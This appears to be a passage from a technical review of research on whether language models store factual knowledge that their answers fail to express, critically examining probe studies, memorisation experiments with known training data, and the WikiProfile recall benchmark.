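Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. They discuss the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found on factual questions as part of that earlier work. But a shifted threshold cannot have caused that gap, because K, the measure used to compute it, only compares the scores of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change which is higher, so K stays the same even if the constant differs from question to question.

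P(True) rises whenever the difference between the logits for "correct" and "incorrect" does, so it already works like a logit margin here. For the Volvo B58, Gemma's P(True) values convert to margins of 3.89 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", 2.77 for "BMW", and 2.53 for "Volvo". All are positive, so Gemma would accept all four answers, much as Qwen3-0.6B accepted every conclusion. A threshold of 3 would correctly reject "BMW", but it would also reject "Volvo" and still accept "BMW Group". Changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking, so "BMW" still outranks "Volvo" and K stays at 5/8.

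For the same reason, adding solved examples to the P(True) prompt may improve K less than hoped. In the logic test, examples greatly improved accuracy but hardly the ranking.

The comparison of AUCs challenges the factual result more seriously, because AUC does not depend on a threshold either. On the logic questions, the probe ranked conclusions 9% better than the margin did at 0.6B, in relative terms, but only 1% better at 8B. On factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues' probe beat P(True) by 14% for an 8B Llama model and 57% for a 9B Gemma model. If output scores can rank answers almost as well as a probe in one test, a large gap in another may mean that the researchers' way of asking for the judgement produced poor output scores.

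Unlike K, Villuri and colleagues' AUC also compares conclusions from different arguments. Suppose the true and false conclusions have margins of 6 and 5 in one argument, and 3 and 2 in another. Each true conclusion has a higher margin than its own false version, but the AUC is 0.75 because the false conclusion at 5 ranks above the true one at 3. Comparing each true conclusion only with its own false version would remove such errors and might have reduced the probe's lead further.

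*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states early in a model's reasoning predict whether its answer will be correct. Across questions, the hidden states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Studies that pool all their questions, including those of Li and colleagues, may therefore miss the kind of information that K measures.

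Several differences between the experiments could explain why the factual gap is larger, including how well the models could do the task. The 8B model was right about 94% of the logic questions when forced to choose, while Gekhman and colleagues' models answered only 21% of the factual questions correctly. On the short maze paths, where the model only partly knew the answer, the probe's relative lead was 20%, larger than Llama's on facts. Both sets of results could be right if output scores generally reflect weak knowledge less well than strong knowledge.

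The labels may matter too, since the P(True) prompt has the model answer with the letter A or B instead of a word. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margins of the larger models could reverse. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above the valid ones, and changing the threshold can't correct that. P(True) can't have reversed to that extent on the factual questions, since it was the best of the external scores in all 12 combinations, but a weaker effect of the letters could have lowered its K and widened the gap. Repeating the measurement with "Yes" and "No" as labels would be an easy way to test this.

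The wrong answers also came from different sources. Villuri and colleagues used false conclusions that did not depend on what the model would have said, while Gekhman and colleagues took wrong answers from the model's own samples. A model that is likely to write "BMW" may also be likely to judge it correct, which would hurt P(True) more than a probe trained to avoid that error.

Park and colleagues' results on exam questions suggest that recalling facts doesn't always produce a large gap. Llama got 45% of the MMLU science and mathematics questions wrong, yet the knowledge probe gained only 0.2 points. But many of these questions require calculation, and their wrong options were not the wrong answers the model gives most often. The questions also cover textbook material rather than obscure facts, such as a little-known musician's record label.

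The logic and maze tests cannot settle the question for stored facts, because the model had to work out a conclusion from information in the prompt, not retrieve something from its parameters. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, and the texts were artificial and in English. Villuri and colleagues did show how a probe can score 0.96 on a model whose answers are worthless, even though none of the difference is deeply hidden. Anyone who reports such a difference for facts now has to show that the probe also beats the model's own margin. Gekhman and colleagues' probe passed a version of that test, with one prompt and one pair of labels.

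## Tests on models whose training data is known

A model can answer a factual question wrongly because the fact wasn't in its training data, because the fact was there but the model didn't learn it, or because the model learned the fact but failed to express it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the model was trained on. For example, when Gemma names BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58, no one outside Google can check whether Gemma's training data included the correct answer, Volvo Buses. Some researchers have therefore trained models on text they wrote themselves, or studied models whose developers publish the training data.

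### Facts that a model memorises but cannot use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small models only on their biographies. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms. The researchers then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies had been in the training data without any questions.

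When trained on one biography per person, the model predicted the first token of a detail more than 99% of the time, given the words before it. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the held-out people. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. A model with five times as many parameters, which read each biography 1,350 times, failed in the same way.

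Varying the text made a large difference:

| Training text for each person | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One biography, shuffled sentences | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, fixed sentence order | 41% |
| Five rewordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on the last layer's hidden states just before each of six details in a biography. In a model trained on one biography per person, the probes predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time at the earlier points, barely better than guessing, but almost every time just before the employer's name. In a model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, they were right almost every time from the first point, before the text had given any details.

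The model trained on single biographies had apparently learned to predict the employer from the details that came before it, such as the birth date and the university. A question supplies only the person's name, which was not enough to predict the employer. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models only a name, the accuracy of their probes closely followed that of the models' answers.

A model can therefore memorise a text without encoding its facts where it can use them to answer questions. This differs from hidden knowledge as Gekhman and colleagues define it, because both the model's answer and the probe at the person's name are wrong. The parameters still contain the information, since the model can complete the biography. So a model may have learned a fact even if it answers the question incorrectly and a probe on the question doesn't recover the fact.

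How well a model can use a fact also depends on the rest of its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five reworded, shuffled biographies each. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text instead did not have this effect. Mixing questions about half of the people into the training data from the start raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, with only one biography per person.

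Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found a similar difference in larger models trained mostly on ordinary web text. They inserted fictional biographies into the training data up to 256 times each. A model with 8 billion parameters (8B), trained on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of a biography, supplied the personal details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt included the preceding text. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name. The models could complete one detail, a long identification code, after the full preceding text and could pick it out from a list, but they could not generate it from the name alone. When a biography appeared many times, the 8B model did better from the name alone if the copies were paraphrases.

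Paraphrasing does not always help this much. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued training OLMo 2, an open model family, on 36 documents published after its original data was collected. Paraphrases helped only when the model processed relatively little text per update. Presenting the same content as a textbook chapter, a blog post or a set of questions and answers helped more, except in the smallest model.

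Their results also show that the apparent amount of learning depends heavily on the measure. In one experiment, training the 7B model on the original documents raised the typical probability of a correct answer more than 500-fold, but raised multiple-choice accuracy only from 34.3% to 37.2%. Since the model already chose correctly about a third of the time before this training, a correct choice is weak evidence that a model learned a fact from a particular text.

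### Counting how often a model saw a fact

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched the training data of nanochat, a family of small open models, for the answers to 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. They looked for passages containing the answer, then used another language model to discard those that mentioned it only by coincidence. The training data contained answers to 66% of the questions. On these, the best models were right only 25% to 28% of the time, depending on the grading method. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five.

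A 1.9-billion-parameter version correctly answered about 20% of the questions that the data covered and 0.8% of the rest, so the search separated seen facts from unseen ones fairly well. Most wrong answers to covered questions were therefore failures to learn or to express a fact in the data. Gu and colleagues looked only at the models' outputs, so they could not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

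In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they tested whether a single linear function could turn the hidden state for any subject into the one for its answer. If so, they could use the function to edit the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model would say he played the guitar instead of the trumpet. These edits worked reliably for relations whose subjects and answers had appeared together in the training data at least about 1,000 times on average for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B.

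The main exception was rare facts. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the edits worked 44% of the time in OLMo 7B. But when the prompt included five solved examples, the model named the right constellation 84% of the time. The hidden states may encode these facts in a form a single linear function cannot capture. For stars, at least, the internal measure gave a lower estimate of the model's knowledge than its answers did, the opposite of what Gekhman and colleagues found with their probe.

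### LUMOS and entities that appear once

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined exposure counts, internal measures and answers in a single study. They used instruct versions of OLMo 2 with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They took passages from the web pages, Wikipedia articles and academic papers in the training data, listed the entities named in them, and counted every exact match of each name in the whole corpus. The language model Qwen2.5 32B wrote a four-option question from each passage. One group of questions was about the most frequent entities, and another was about entities whose names appeared exactly once.

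The questions about facts the models could not have seen covered events after March 25, 2025, OLMo 2's cutoff date. They came from RealTime QA, a collection of news-quiz questions, and from Wikipedia articles on current events.

The models answered each question 11 times, once with greedy decoding and ten times with sampling at temperature 1. Accuracy is the share of these answers that were correct. Ye and colleagues also trained two kinds of classifier on the hidden states: a linear probe for correctness, and a classifier based on Azaria and Mitchell's method that chose one of the four options. These are the results for prompts without solved examples:

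| Entities | Model | Accuracy | Linear probe score | Accuracy of four-option classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen once | 7B | 53.6 | 84.3 | 75.7 |
| Seen once | 13B | 60.9 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Seen once | 32B | 68.2 | 84.3 | 79.4 |
| Frequent | 7B | 86.5 | 82.3 | 90.8 |
| Frequent | 13B | 87.7 | 82.8 | 91.3 |
| Frequent | 32B | 92.2 | 72.3 | 93.0 |

The study's main result is the difference between 84% and 54% for once-seen entities at 7B. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rare facts but fails to express them, and that this gap narrows as models grow. On unseen events, the 7B model's accuracy was about 33% and its probe scores were between 61 and 64, while the 32B model's probe scores were about 51.

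### What a probe score of 84 means

The 84 and the 54 measure different things. The probe learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, so guessing would score 50. The model chose among four options, so guessing would score 25%.

The number of options alone can account for much of the difference. Suppose a score ranks the right option above any given wrong one 84% of the time. To choose correctly among four options, it has to rank the right one above all three wrong ones. If the three comparisons are independent, this happens 0.84³, or about 59%, of the time. If the scores of right and wrong options instead follow bell curves of equal width, which is more realistic, the figure is about 68%. On four-option questions, the score would therefore exceed the model's 54% by about 5 to 14 points, rather than 30.

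The 84 is the probe's average score for the correct answers in the test set, converted to a percentage, rather than a success rate. The calculation leaves out the wrong answers. A probe that gave every answer 0.84, right or wrong, would also get 84, while one that gave every right answer 0.60 and every wrong answer 0.10 would get 60, even though it separates them perfectly.

The first of these extremes is unlikely on the kinds of question the probe was trained on. Its training data had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so its average score on that data must be about 0.5. If the right answers average 0.84 there, the wrong ones average about 0.16. The probe therefore probably separates right from wrong answers on the text it was trained on, but on a different kind of question, all its scores could shift up or down together.

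The probe scores also vary in ways unexpected for a measure of stored facts. They are higher for entities seen once than for frequent ones, by two points at 7B and 12 points at 32B. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised the 32B model's score on frequent entities from 72.3 to 87.0, while its accuracy stayed at 92%. The examples can't have added facts to the model's parameters, so at least some of the variation in scores is unrelated to how much the model has learned.

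### Comparing ranks instead of values

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the values of different measures are not directly comparable, so they compare ranks. For the frequent and once-seen entities, they rank 24 combinations of entity group, model size and prompt from best to worst on each measure. Once-seen entities at 7B rank 23rd for accuracy but 9th for the probe score. They take this as evidence that the hidden states contain more than the answers express.

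Comparing ranks removes the difference in scale but doesn't establish what the probe score measures. If the probe scores were random, any combination would have an average rank of 12.5, so one that ranked 23rd for accuracy would move up by about ten places on average. A combination that ranked first for accuracy would usually move down, as frequent entities at 32B do, falling from first for accuracy to last for the probe score. If a rise in rank meant that a model encodes facts it doesn't express, this fall would mean that the model expresses facts it doesn't encode.

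Ye and colleagues also say that the upward shift occurs for seen text but not for unseen events, but their ranking of 48 combinations does not support this at 7B. Seen web text moves up 18 places, from 23rd for accuracy to 5th for the probe score. Unseen current events move up 17 places, from 46th to 29th, and the news-quiz questions move up 14. The shift at this size is therefore weak evidence of whether the model saw the facts.

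### A classifier that faces the same four options

The four-option classifier is a better comparison because it does the same task as the model. It also behaves more like a measure of knowledge, scoring higher for frequent entities than for rare ones at every model size. On entities seen once in training, it beat the model by 22 points at 7B, 17 at 13B and 11 at 32B. On frequent entities, it led by at most about four points.

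Part of this lead comes from how the study calculates accuracy. If a model gives the right option 60% of the time and spreads the rest over the other three, it scores 0.6 on that question, even though its preferred answer is right. The classifier always chooses its highest-scoring option, so it would get full credit for the same preference. On once-seen entities, the 7B model gave its most frequent answer in 74% of attempts. If that figure were the same for every question and the other answers were spread evenly, its most frequent answer would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 54% under the study's calculation. The real figure is probably lower, because models tend to be more consistent when they are right. Reporting greedy accuracy separately would show how much of the lead remains.

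The classifier may also have learned to recognise right options by their style, since a language model wrote both the right and wrong options. Ye and colleagues don't report a control like the one in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, where a probe saw only the proposed conclusions.

### Unseen events with high probe scores

The low probe scores on unseen events depend on how Ye and colleagues selected the questions. To exclude anything the models might have known already, they first asked each question without options, 11 times per model. They removed every question that any of the three models answered correctly even once. This leaves questions whose answers the models would not expect, whereas the questions about seen text did not go through the same filter. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues also give results without it. These are the figures for the 7B model:

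| Questions | Accuracy | Linear probe score | Accuracy of four-option classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen web text | 70.1 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Unseen current events, filtered | 32.9 | 64.3 | 52.9 |
| Unseen current events, unfiltered | 47.5 | 80.8 | 67.1 |
| Unseen news quizzes, filtered | 33.9 | 60.9 | 34.6 |
| Unseen news quizzes, unfiltered | 24.6 | 41.6 | 37.6 |

Without the filter, the probe score for current events is almost as high as for seen web text, and at 32B it is higher (83.0 compared with 78.3). The model can't have stored facts about events that happened after its training data ended, so a high score does not require the model to have seen the fact. The scores for the news quizzes stay low, which suggests that the source of the questions strongly affects the score. The filter removes questions that the models could answer, yet it raised the 7B model's accuracy on the quizzes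 from 24.6% to 33.9%.

The four-option classifier has the same problem. It beat the 7B model by 20 points on unfiltered current events, close to its 22-point lead on once-seen entities. At 13B, its lead was 22 points on current events and 17 points on once-seen entities. If a classifier beats the model by this much on facts the model never saw, a similar lead on rare facts is not good evidence that the model stored them.

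A classifier can succeed on unseen events if some options are more plausible than others. The hidden states may reflect general knowledge that suggests one outcome is more likely, or some events may have been predictable from earlier news. The same applies to rare entities. One solved example in the study's prompts is a question about the architectural style of St. John in the Wilderness in Nainital, with the options modern, Gothic, baroque and Renaissance. A reader who has never heard of the building could guess from the name that it is a church and choose Gothic, the right answer.

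Guessing may even explain most of the models' accuracy on once-seen entities, which was 54% at 7B and 68% at 32B, compared with 48% and 61% on unfiltered current events. Accuracy well above 25% therefore does not show that the models learned a fact from a single mention. The six- or seven-point difference does not measure such learning either, because the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

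A single mention may also leave little trace in the model. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies of a text had less effect in a larger training set, and that a 1B model could forget text that appeared only in the first quarter of training. They list OLMo 2 7B's training data at 4 trillion tokens, 40 times as much as the smaller of their training sets.

On the other hand, a model may have had more exposure to an entity than a count of one implies. Exact matching misses alternative spellings, paraphrases and later references such as "she" or "the company". *LMEnt* (2025), an index of entities in a smaller training corpus, contains about 400 million mentions. The method that links such references to their entities found 310 million of these mentions, some of which other methods also found. Counting names also doesn't measure exposure to a fact, because a passage can mention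 an obscure person while describing something that thousands of other documents explain. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their counts may miss indirect exposure.

LUMOS shows a large difference in accuracy between frequent and once-seen entities, which shrinks from 33 points at 7B to 24 at 32B. It also shows that classifiers trained on hidden states can choose the correct option more often than the models do in their sampled answers, especially for smaller models. It does not show that the 7B model stores 84% of once-seen facts, or that failed retrieval explains the 30-point gap. To support those claims, the classifier would have to do better on once-seen facts than on matched facts absent from the training data, with questions from the same source and options in the same style. Comparison with an untrained copy of the model would also be useful, since *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports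 that a probe reached 92.8% accuracy on one grammatical task before the model had learned anything.

### The models' judgement of their own answers

Ye and colleagues also asked the models whether their own answers were correct. The 32B model judged its answers correctly 84% of the time on questions from academic papers in the training data, but only 53% to 55% of the time on filtered unseen events. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to assess itself collapses on facts it has not seen.

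The 7B model correctly judged whether its answers were right 28% of the time on the academic questions and 66% of the time on unseen current events. These results suggest that the model was underconfident, although Ye and colleagues attribute them to overconfidence. If it had called every answer wrong, its judgements would have been right 24.5% of the time on the academic questions, because it answered 75.5% of them correctly. On current events, they would have been right 67% of the time. Both figures are close to the actual results. The model also accepted only about 14% of its correct answers to the academic questions.

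The 7B model may simply have been biased toward "incorrect", as Qwen3-0.6B was toward YES in the logic test. Ye and colleagues recorded only the chosen label, so their results can't show how well the model's output scores ranked the answers. They also didn't compare their classifiers with the best output-based score for each option, a comparison that the definition of hidden knowledge requires.

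## Frontier models tested on the text their facts came from

Outside researchers can't probe GPT-5's internals or look up how often a fact appeared in its training data, but they can be fairly sure that OpenAI and Google trained their models on Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues gave models the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before a particular name or date, and checked whether the models could supply it. They then asked about the same fact without the article. If a model succeeds only with the article, they conclude that it has stored the fact but can't recall it. The title calls these facts "lost keys" and facts that the model never stored "empty shelves".

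### Ten questions about one fact

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts with ten questions each. One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band. Three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. These are the ten questions, slightly reworded:

| Test | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article's opening, up to the word "bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
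| Contextual question | The same opening, then a question asking for the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question (two phrasings) | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again? | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question (two phrasings) | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice (four versions) | Each direct and reverse question with four options | As above |

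The first two tests measure encoding. The contextual question is included because a chat model might continue the article sensibly without naming the bassist. The direct and reverse questions measure knowledge. Each has one phrasing close to the article's wording and another that sounds like ordinary speech. The multiple-choice questions measure recognition.

Gemini 2.5 Pro selected facts from 10,000 article openings, wrote the questions, and used Google Search to look for other valid answers. A fact was discarded if any of its questions failed a check. The researchers then read the 237 facts on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them.

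They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking (the intermediate text a model writes before its answer). Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1, which produced about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the responses, and a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.

### Five categories

A model passes a question if more than half of its responses are correct, excluding partly correct answers and refusals. With c correct and i incorrect responses, the grade is c / (c + i). A model that names Paterson in six of eight completions and answers incorrectly in the other two passes with a grade of 0.75.

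A fact is encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tests. The researchers ran these tests without thinking, because thinking might let a model work out an answer that it hadn't stored. A fact is known if the model passes all four direct and reverse questions. Combining the two gives five categories, shown here for the bassist:

| Category | With the article's opening | Four questions, no thinking | Four questions, thinking |
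|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Names Paterson | All right | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Names Paterson | At least one wrong | All right |
| Recall failure | Names Paterson | At least one wrong | At least one wrong |
| Inference without encoding | Doesn't name him | At least one wrong | All right |
| Encoding failure | Doesn't name him | At least one wrong | At least one wrong |

Therefore, a model that always names Paterson when asked for the bassist still has a recall failure if it answers "Deacon Blue" when asked which band he formed.

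### What the models encoded and recalled

The table gives the results for eight of the models as percentages of facts. It leaves out inference without encoding, which was at most 1% for these models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
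| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. GPT-5 encoded but did not directly recall 34% of all facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. With thinking, these shares fell to 12% and 11%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, now limits how accurately the best models answer factual questions.

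GPT-4.1 recalled more facts directly than GPT-5, although the two encoded about the same number. GPT-5 normally thinks before it answers, so it may have had less training in answering with thinking switched off. This may be why it recalled some facts only with thinking.

In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The share of encoded facts that the models directly recalled also rose, from about 6% in the 1B model to 24% in the 4B, 37% in the 12B and 47% in the 27B. This suggests that recall improves with size, although the researchers infer that larger models store more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them. Recall failures remained common because the larger models had encoded many more facts.

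Further training may also improve access to encoded facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a model's own rare correct answers made its direct recall of those facts reliable without adding new knowledge. The training worked only for facts the model already answered correctly on occasion.

### One pass in two against four in four

The definitions set a lower bar for encoding than for knowledge. Calderon and colleagues chose this deliberately because they reasoned that one successful reproduction proves a fact is stored, while real knowledge shouldn't depend on the wording or direction of a question. But these definitions would produce a gap between encoding and knowledge even if the article's text made no difference.

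Suppose a model passes each test 90% of the time, independently of the others. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the two encoding tests. It fails both for 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of facts, so 99% count as encoded. It passes all four knowledge tests for only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of facts. A third of the facts would then count as encoded but not recalled, even though all six tests were equally hard. The actual figures are similar, at 98% and 72% for Gemini 3 Pro and 95% and 62% for GPT-5.

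In practice the results are related, since a model that fails one phrasing will often fail the other. If the results always agreed, the model would encode and know the same 90% of the facts. The real tests fall between full independence and full agreement, so the difference between 98% and 72% doesn't show how much harder it is to recall a fact than to complete the article.

The researchers also tested whether phrasing mattered and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. But they compared overall success rates, and phrasing can lower the number of known facts without changing those rates. For example, if a model passes each of two phrasings for 80% of facts but fails on different facts each time, it passes both for only 60%.

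The strict rule makes a large difference to GPT-5's results. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. The rule therefore counts about 35% as not directly recalled. In roughly half of these cases, GPT-5 got both direct questions right and failed only in reverse. For example, it could name a band's bassist but couldn't name the band when given the bassist. Only the other 17% of encoded facts are cases where GPT-5 produced an answer with the article and then failed at least one question asking for that same answer.

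Under the strict rule, a single flawed question can also make a known fact count as a recall failure. One reverse question asks who watched the film *The UFO Incident* on the night that a man named Mike Rogers admitted a job was behind schedule. The gold answer is "Walton and Rogers", which a model could easily miss even if it knew the story. The researchers checked 50 facts that three of four strong models had got wrong and found three errors, so flawed questions probably explain only a small part of the gap.

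It would be fairer to compare the contextual question with the direct question. The two have the same answer and nearly the same wording, so any difference in the pass rate would come from the article's text.

Several of the study's results don't have this problem, because the study applied the same tests and the same rule to both sides of each comparison. These results include the fall in encoding failures across the Gemma models, the difference between direct and reverse questions, and the improvement with thinking.

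### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The researchers conclude that models usually store rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

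The 21-point gap is good evidence that rare facts are harder to recall, since both groups faced the same four questions. The contrast between the 5-point and 21-point gaps is much weaker evidence, because the definitions would create a contrast anyway. Suppose the tests are independent and a model passes each one 93% of the time for popular facts and 77% of the time for rare facts. Encoding a fact requires passing only one of two tests, so the model would encode 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.7% of the rare ones, a gap of about 5 points and almost exactly the figures for Gemini 3 Pro. But it would know only 75% of the popular facts and 35% of the rare ones, a gap of 40 points, because knowing a fact requires passing all four tests.

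Page views are also only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data. The researchers expect a more direct measure to show a stronger pattern.

### Reversed questions and multiple choice

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. The difference remained when the researchers included all facts, not just encoded ones. Counting only encoded facts could have favoured the direct questions, because they have the same answers as the encoding tests. The difference also remained when the researchers compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

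The disadvantage disappeared when the models chose from four options, and blind guessing can't explain why. The researchers shuffled the options so that each position was correct twice in eight attempts. A model that always picked the first option would score 2 out of 8 and fail the question, and one that picked at random would pass less than 3% of the time.

Some reverse questions may have had easier options, though. For the band that Paterson formed, the choices were Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Friends Again appears in the question as the earlier band, so a model can rule it out without knowing anything about Paterson.

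Calderon and colleagues take the multiple-choice results to mean that the models have learned the association in both directions but can't recall it in reverse. But a model that can only get from the band to the bassist could still choose correctly by starting from "Love and Money" among the options, so the results don't show that it can get from Paterson to the band.

### Facts recovered by thinking

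The models trained to think before answering used thinking to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not directly recalled, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The researchers argue that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already encoded.

The difference between encoded and other facts partly reflects how many answers had to improve. A fact that failed one of the four questions needs one better answer, but facts that a model can't produce even with the article are more likely to have failed all four. Gemini 3 Pro also had only about 40 such facts.

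Thinking added the most points where recall without it was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between the two types. But Gemini 3 Pro had more rare facts left to recover, and thinking recovered a smaller share of them. Of the encoded facts the model had missed without thinking, it recovered about 55% of the rare ones and 73% of the popular ones with thinking.

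### Whether the article gives the answer away

A model might complete an article correctly by inferring the answer from the text instead of recalling it. The researchers tried to prevent this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro reject completions that were easy to guess. For example, it was supposed to reject "Iran" as the completion of a passage that gave the Strait of Hormuz's name in Persian. Of 33,709 candidates, 12,031 passed this and two other checks.

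The filter may still have let some guessable answers through. Its instructions included, as an acceptable example, a passage about an old stadium in Athens that was refurbished and then hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of an event. Many readers could guess the answer, which is the first modern Olympics. The instructions for writing questions included a passage about a dangerous American football tackle associated with the player Roy Williams. The question was what the press calls the rule against the tackle, and the answer was "The Roy Williams Rule". The researchers kept the articles behind these examples out of the benchmark, but the examples still showed Gemini what to accept.

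Two results limit how much guessing could have inflated the encoding rates. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the articles rarely make the answer obvious, though a stronger model could infer more from the same text. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly, without the article, for about 79% of all facts. Even if it had guessed the completions for all the other facts, its encoding rate would fall only from 95% to 79%. Most of its remaining recall failures would then involve reverse questions.

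WikiProfile has no control using articles that the models can't have seen, such as articles about events after the models' training data ended. The share of those articles that a model completed correctly would show how often it can work out the fact from the text alone. The LUMOS results suggest that this share could be substantial, since OLMo 2 7B chose the right option for nearly half of the unfiltered questions about events after its training data ended.

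In the first-token experiments by Sok and colleagues, larger models made fewer errors, but supplying the correct first token still fixed a similar share of them. That share was between 40% and 50% in 13 of the 16 models, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters. This fits the idea that recall failures persist in larger models, although the token also hints at the answer.

A correct completion also doesn't show what kind of link the model has learned. The passage about Love and Money names the band's guitarist, drummer and keyboardist, but the direct question names none of them. A model may have learned "Bobby Paterson" only as the name that follows the other three, which is how Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned single biographies. Such a fact would count as encoded in WikiProfile. To recall it from the band's name, though, the model might need to learn a new association, not just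 retrieve an existing one.

### Facts that models recall separately but fail to combine

A model can recall each fact a question depends on and still answer wrongly when there is more than one. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. Their example is a physicist who made major contributions to the field but did not formulate special relativity. If the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, the answer is Fermi.

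For each pair, they also asked the model two separate questions, one about each scientist, to check whether it knew the deciding facts. They call these questions "probes", but they are ordinary closed-book questions and involve no hidden states. The table gives the results in percent, with less and more thinking:

| Model | Wrong scientist, all questions | Both facts right | Wrong scientist when both facts right | Wrong scientist otherwise |
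|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9 | 76.3 | 19.0 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2 | 86.3 | 2.6 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2 | 59.5 | 34.5 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6 | 79.3 | 6.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5 | 97.1 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2 | 97.7 | 2.6 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8 | 85.5 | 7.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3 | 87.0 | 6.2 | 37.2 |

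With little thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both facts right for 76% of the pairs but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. The share for Gemini was about 80%, but this is weak evidence about how well Gemini combines facts, because it nearly always got both facts right and so most of its few errors had to be of this kind. Every model did better when it knew both facts, so missing knowledge also accounts for some of the errors.

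When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore compare the facts when the prompt supplied them, but had more trouble when they had to recall and compare them at the same time.

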